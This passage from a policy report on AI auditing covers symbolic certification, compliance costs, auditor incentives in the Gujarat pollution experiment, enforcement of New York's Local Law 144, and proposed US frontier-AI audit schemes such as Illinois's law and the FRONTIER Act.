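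### Paperwork that protects the company

Critics think audits often change a company's documents but not its products. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues argue that many firms adopt safety standards symbolically, to improve their image and satisfy outsiders, and that the paperwork can shift attention from practice to procedures. The South Korean factories fit this description, since they had better attitudes to safety on paper but no clear reduction in injuries. But neither study measured how seriously managers used the standard from day to day, so symbolic adoption is only one possible explanation.

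A certificate can also do harm if it stops people from looking further. In August 2012, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. Foreign buyers who relied on the certificate had less reason to send their own inspectors.

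An AI company could use a certificate in the same way. Suppose the CV company learns that its software rejects too many older applicants. It could show customers its risk assessment, signed test reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, all of them genuine, without mentioning that the tests never compared age groups. The more complete the file, the harder it would be for a customer to argue that the company had been careless. Engineers might also spend time on the file instead of on a better test.

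These objections carry less weight against an auditor who tests the product and can block its release.

### What compliance costs

In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would cost the supplier another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal 5 to 9 per cent of the system's price.

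These figures leave out much of the cost for a company without a quality management system. A study for the Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. At the lower estimate, set-up would cost a company with ten high-risk products €19,300 per product, while a start-up with one product would have to recover the full €193,000 from that product's sales. All these figures are forecasts made before the Act was final, and they exclude the cost of delaying a useful product.

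Whether such spending is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose a yearly audit of the hospital alert costs €40,000 and reduces late treatment by 4 per cent, matching the effect of the federal inspections. At one hospital with six late treatments a year, the audit would prevent about one case every four years, at a cost of about €167,000 per case. If 50 such hospitals used the alert, a single audit covering them all would prevent 12 cases a year, at about €3,300 each.

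Inspections compare well with this. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or between $1,400 and $4,250 per serious injury prevented, depending on which estimate is right. Employers also paid to fix the hazards. Levine calculated that a California inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years, but only about $33,000 came directly from lower insurance claims. The rest is based on a survey in which executives estimated that each dollar of claims brings another two to five dollars of indirect costs.

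Neither lottery showed that inspections damaged businesses, but the California sample was too small to rule out damage. Its results are compatible with anything from an 8 per cent fall in sales to a 9 per cent rise.

### Ways to reduce the burden

Supporters of audits reply that effort should depend on risk. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries if it had used machine learning to choose the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Choosing those with the highest predicted number of injuries would have worked nearly as well. An AI regulator could similarly start with widely used products that can cause serious harm, but it would lack OSHA's years of injury records.

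Lighter audits for low-risk companies may achieve less. In Alberta, certification had a weaker effect under the scheme's small-employer version. The lighter audit may not be the cause, since small firms differ from large ones in other ways. But a regulator should not assume that a cheaper audit gives the same protection.

Another reply is that audits save money by finding faults early. Kim and colleagues say that problems found early are typically easier and cheaper to fix, a common belief in software engineering. They offer no data, and the general evidence for the belief is weaker than its popularity suggests. Tim Menzies and colleagues studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that late repairs did not consistently take much more effort than early ones.

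The argument is more convincing for some faults than for others. If the CV company has mislabelled some of its data, it can correct the labels and retrain the model. But if it has built the product to imitate unfair past hiring decisions, it may have to start again. An early audit should therefore focus on the product's purpose and the outcome it predicts, and leave detailed checks until there is something to test.

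Engineers can also let their tools write many of the records. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a paper on the software development lifecycle, explains that an AI system's behaviour depends on its code, data, data processing, model, prompts and computing environment. If tools save the version of each one, an auditor can trace a prediction back to the code and data that produced it. A model registry, a catalogue of a company's models, can add each version's test results and show which version customers are using.

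The same tools can block a release automatically. Like the hospital alert's test, the "validation gate" Alenezi describes limits the chance of accepting a version that misses its targets. A tool that runs such a test before every update also produces the auditor's evidence, so nobody has to reconstruct it later.

For the CV company, this would make it easy to find out which model ranked a particular applicant and how that model had scored. The tools would not show why managers accepted a three-point gap between men and women, or whether anyone had asked job applicants what they thought. Someone still has to make and defend those decisions. Easier record-keeping could even make the critics' problem worse, because a company could produce thousands of pages that nobody reads. Alenezi acknowledges that researchers have not adequately measured how much these engineering practices help.

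### A trial of audits

A convincing trial would assign audits at random, as Kim and colleagues recommend, and follow the products for several years. Researchers could recruit makers of hospital software when they first propose a product, and divide them into four groups:

- a lifecycle audit, with serious faults fixed before release;
- the same audit, with findings that are only advice;
- narrow tests that cost as much as the audit;
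- the company's usual practice.

The researchers should assign whole companies to groups, because a team that learns from an audit may improve its other products too. Comparing the first two groups would show whether audits need consequences to work, as the research on inspections suggests. The group with narrow tests matters because almost any extra scrutiny might help, and a company with €40,000 to spend needs to know which kind helps most.

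Doctors who did not know which group a product belonged to would review a random sample of patient records and count cases of harm. The researchers could not rely on the companies' incident reports, since audits might make companies report more incidents. The researchers would publish their analysis plan in advance and keep every company in its original group, even if it dropped out of the audit. They would also record staff hours, delays and cancelled products. Cancelling a product might prevent harm or deprive patients of something useful, so the doctors should also review patient records from hospitals that had planned to use it.

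The less audits help, the larger the trial needed to detect their benefit. Suppose the doctors would normally find 12 late treatments per product. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent reduction, the trial would need at least 30 products in each group, and more if the products varied widely. To detect a 4 per cent reduction, it would need about 800 in each group, or 3,200 across the four groups. Lee and colleagues' study of recalls included only 950 AI devices. A realistic trial could therefore confirm a large benefit but could not rule out a small one.

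Regulators could run a cheaper version when the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. They are unlikely to have enough staff to inspect every provider at once, so they could choose the first ones by lottery. They should keep the full list so that the providers not chosen can serve as a comparison group. The California researchers had no such list and had to find a comparison group themselves.

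## Who should audit, with what access, and who should pay?

Most outside AI auditors depend on the company they examine to choose them, pay them and decide whether to hire them again. Government inspectors, by contrast, earn the same salary whatever they find. Outside auditors see less of a company than its employees do, but they have less reason to be lenient. If they depend on the company's fees, they may lose that advantage and still lack an employee's access.

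Suppose a company that sells CV-sorting software pays a consultancy €40,000 a year to audit the software. If the consultancy reports that the software rejects too many older applicants, it may lose €200,000 in fees over the next five years to a more lenient competitor. It earns nothing extra for finding the fault. Even if nobody offers a bribe, this may lead the consultancy to agree to a narrower scope or choose milder words.

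### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report them to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half of them, picked at random, came under new rules:

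- *Assignment*: The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
- *Payment*: The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the plant.
- *Checks*: Other technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- *Bonuses*: In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The remaining plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors, who typically reported emissions just below the legal limit. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on particulates, the fine dust that damages lungs, when 59 per cent actually did.

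Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical gap between one plant and the average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest only under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than the auditors' skill.

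The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. The experiment also involved a quantity that a second technician could remeasure. An AI regulator could similarly recheck an error rate, but two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether a developer's safety policy is adequate. Gujarat also had a legal limit on emissions, so an honest report could get a plant into trouble, whereas an honest AI audit may change nothing where the law sets no limit.

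### What happened under New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish the results. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 students to look for these audits in autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect. The students acted as job-seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

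The 95 per cent of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the way it uses one. It might also be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether the missing audit breaks the law. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

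Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.80, the usual warning sign of discrimination. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.80. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers withheld bad results, but the pattern is what one would expect if they did.

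Employers had a good reason to withhold audit results. Those that didn't publish could be fined up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year if the city counted one violation a day. Publishing a low ratio could give applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more. The risk of a fine was also small, because the city relied on complaints to find violations, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints.

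New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, later reviewed how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review, published in December 2025, found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department in charge. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set.

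In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the city told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Their firm offers bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. The 17 possible problems concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the independence of the auditors and how employers posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so neither review covered employers that had published none.

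### Which failures better enforcement could fix

The hotline and the superficial reviews were failures of enforcement. The department had a formal workbook for investigations and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law. It also didn't routinely check whether employers had renewed their audits each year. New procedures and better training could fix these problems without a change in the law.

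Other failures came from the law's design:

- *Scope*: Employers decide whether they rely on a tool heavily enough for the law to apply. Two employers can use the same product and have different duties.
- *No pass mark*: The law requires employers to publish a bad ratio but not to improve it, which gives them a reason to keep it secret.
- *Access*: The duty falls on the employer, but the vendor often holds the data. IAPP's *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144* points out that the law does not oblige vendors to cooperate. Some also lack data on applicants' race and sex.
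- *Independence*: Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 people involved in these audits and found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor.
- *Publication*: There is no central register. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked for every public audit from July 2023 to early November 2024 and, after considerable difficulty, found 116.

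The lack of complaints probably has two causes. Applicants can't easily tell when a tool has ranked them, which is a flaw in the design, and those who did complain might have complained to the wrong office.

Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report the comptroller's view that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. Both could be partly right if the department is allowed to look for suspicious employers on its own initiative but cannot force them to hand over documents.

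The department fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and accepted one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a way to find violations without them, or to fully investigate every violation the comptroller suspected. It cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because the department mostly waits for complaints.

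Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the score. They also suggest a central register, a minimum ratio and legal protection for employers that publish. The last two could conflict. Protection from lawsuits would give employers less reason to hide a low ratio, but applicants would lose a way to hold employers to account. Time-limited protection for employers that fix the problem might be a reasonable compromise.

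The law did have some effect. One company told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Whether this helped applicants depends on how biased the recruiters are, and no law requires employers to publish that.

### Illinois's annual audits

Newer US proposals deal mainly with the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They focus on how these developers control dangers such as cyberattacks and help with weapons, while the New York law covers bias in a particular tool.

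In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of these developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. California and New York had considered similar requirements, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that neither state's law includes them. The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, which gives auditors time to hire staff and develop methods.

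Illinois's audit requirement applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

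The weak point is the criterion, because a developer whose framework promises little can comply with it easily.

### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a bill in Congress in July 2026 that would go further (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill sets out two kinds of examination (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The broader group consists of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would need an annual audit of whether they comply with their own framework, which would have to meet minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

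The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over the same period, would also need continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation. The assessors would judge whether the safeguards are adequate, including for models that only employees use. They would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. They would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the company could not edit it first.

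Assessors would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the report would have to describe any important limits on what the assessors could see. New York's auditors have no comparable right to a vendor's data.

The test of adequacy is much harder to apply than a limit on emissions. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor would have to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small and uncertain chance of a deadly attack. Two assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, so a company could look for the one more likely to agree with it.

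CBS News reported in September 2026 that OpenAI supported parts of the bill (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among those the bill aims to displace. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, developers might never undergo the Illinois audits.

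### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is already in place but voluntary. Under it, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish.

The companies are due to hire the auditors a month before their 31 January 2027 deadline to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place. An auditor could therefore start work before the company has written the standards to audit against. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same date, which leaves little time for a thorough audit.

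Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. A firm that helped design a company's safety controls could also be hired to judge them.

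| Scheme | What auditors examine | Criteria | Who chooses the auditor | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Whether the developer follows its safety framework | The developer's own framework | The developer | The public sees a redacted version, which also goes to the state's emergency agency and attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The same, with a review of internal controls | The developer's framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | The developer | The public sees a redacted version; the Commerce Department also receives an unredacted copy |
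| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment | Whether the safeguards are adequate | Whether expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The developer, from a list of licensed organisations | The Commerce Department and the developer see the full report; the public sees a redacted version |
| White House accord | Whether safety controls work | None defined in the accord; internal standards due by 31 January 2027 | The company | A board committee oversees the findings; the published deadlines do not mention public release |

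All of these schemes let the company choose and pay its auditor. None adopts the central change in the Gujarat experiment, although the FRONTIER Act includes some of the experiment's checks.

### Accreditation and licensing

Accreditation means an outside body confirms an auditor's competence and procedures. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes steps towards it. California has passed one law to develop standards for verification organisations and another that creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from working. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. The coalition is a campaign group that advised lawmakers on these measures.

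Accreditation could keep out auditors who don't understand the systems they examine. It would also help the smaller companies that buy AI products, because they can't easily judge an auditor's technical skill. But it does little to stop auditors from wanting to please their clients. When the researchers found so many false reports in Gujarat, the state already required auditors to be certified and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

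The coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on every report. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. The case also shows that the fear of ruin may not be enough to keep an auditor strict. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, so a strict audit would have put both fees at risk.

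A strict licensing system could also leave too few auditors, especially in a field that needs experts on biological weapons and computer security. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting a licensed organisation subcontract specialist work while remaining responsible for the result. It also requires an annual government report on whether there are enough assessors and how independent they are.

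### An overseer of auditors

After Enron collapsed, Congress barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms' work. In 2023, the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in about 46 per cent of the audits they examined. The inspectors choose many audits because those audits look risky, so the average audit is probably better. Even so, licensed auditors with decades of experience and detailed standards often fall short.

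An AI overseer could similarly choose a sample of completed audits, ask for the evidence and repeat some of the tests. The Commerce Department could do some of this under the FRONTIER Act, which lets it order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. It could also revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards.

However, the bill weakens another incentive, the threat of lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue a licensed assessor for a careless audit, only for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove to a high standard. This protection may persuade firms to enter a market in which one mistake could otherwise bankrupt them. But it makes the threat of losing a licence, and therefore the quality of the overseer, much more important.

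A weak overseer can miss problems in the audits it reviews. In New York, the city's department looked at 32 audits and missed most of the problems that a second reviewer suspected. An overseer needs staff who can repeat an audit's calculations, and someone else should occasionally check the overseer's work.

Government staff could also verify companies' claims directly. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's frontier AI law as a system in which companies design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, while public bodies check the claims. Public verification avoids the problem of private fees, but governments would still need scarce experts, whom AI companies can usually pay more. Officials may also face political pressure to approve or reject a particular company.

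### Other ways of paying

The most direct remedy would be to copy Gujarat. Developers would pay into a fund, and a public body would assign and pay the auditors. The FRONTIER Act already makes large developers pay a fee for a federal register, so collecting the money should not be difficult. The cost would not be a serious burden for the largest companies. Developers fall into the bill's top group if they spend $10 billion over three years, and an audit costing $5 million a year would take up 0.15 per cent of that.

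Assigning auditors at random would be harder. Gujarat had many similar plants and many auditors who could test chimney emissions. There are only a few frontier developers, and an auditor who understands one company's systems may need months to learn another's. The public body could draw lots among teams with the right skills and security arrangements, then keep the chosen team for two or three years. A fixed term would let auditors learn the systems without depending on the company for renewal.

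If a lottery proved impractical, the company's independent directors could choose the auditor instead of its managers. US law has required this for listed companies' financial audits since the Enron scandal. This would be a smaller change than a lottery, because directors also have an interest in the company's reputation, but it would at least stop executives from replacing an auditor who had criticised their decisions. The companies in the White House accord could do this without waiting for Congress.

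Bonuses for accuracy would suit some tests better than others. An overseer could rerun a bias audit on the same hiring data and reward an auditor whose figures matched. Rewarding auditors simply for the number of faults they report would be a mistake, because it would give them a reason to exaggerate minor ones.

### Audits of the wrong thing

An honest, well-paid auditor can still examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology lists eight factors it considers necessary for outside assessment to work. It warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

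These warnings apply to the US proposals. The FRONTIER Act treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that discriminated against thousands of job applicants would fall outside this definition. The assessors' legal immunity and the limit on state laws could also leave the public with fewer remedies than before if the Commerce Department enforced the law weakly.

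The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. But it stresses that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that experts do not agree on the main risks. Changing who pays the auditor would not solve either problem.

Accreditation therefore looks useful but insufficient. Changing how auditors are paid has the best evidence behind it, provided that someone also checks their work. For hiring tools, New York could start by adding a register and rechecking a sample of audits. For frontier developers, the more urgent need is audit criteria that the companies do not write themselves.

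### Testing the remedies

New York could run a version of the Gujarat experiment. Some employers would continue to choose their auditors, while the city would randomly assign auditors to the rest and pay those auditors from a common fund. A separate team would then repeat every audit without knowing which group the employer was in. The main measure would be how often the original audits missed or concealed a serious problem.

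Suppose 30 per cent of ordinary audits contained such an error, and assigned auditors reduced this to 10 per cent. The city would need about 60 audits in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That total of about 120 is slightly more than the 116 public audits that Gerchick and colleagues found, so the city would first have to learn which other employers use these tools. It should also count employers that claim to have stopped using a tool after the lottery, because those with the worst results would have the strongest reason to drop out.

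More honest reports would be only a partial success. The plants in Gujarat also polluted less, so the city should track selection rates for several years to see whether the gaps between groups narrow. If the reports improved but the gaps did not narrow, the reason would probably be that employers have no limit they must meet.

There are too few frontier developers for a trial of this kind. Instead, two teams could audit the same company at the same time without seeing each other's work, one chosen by the company and the other assigned and paid by a regulator. A few trusted employees could plant harmless faults in copies of the records, such as a missing approval or an altered test log, so that everyone could later see which team found and reported more.

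If the assigned team did better at all six companies in the White House accord, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because the probability would be 1 in 64 if the two teams at each company were equally good and there were no ties. If the teams the companies chose reported as many faults and described them as plainly, there would be little reason to change who pays.
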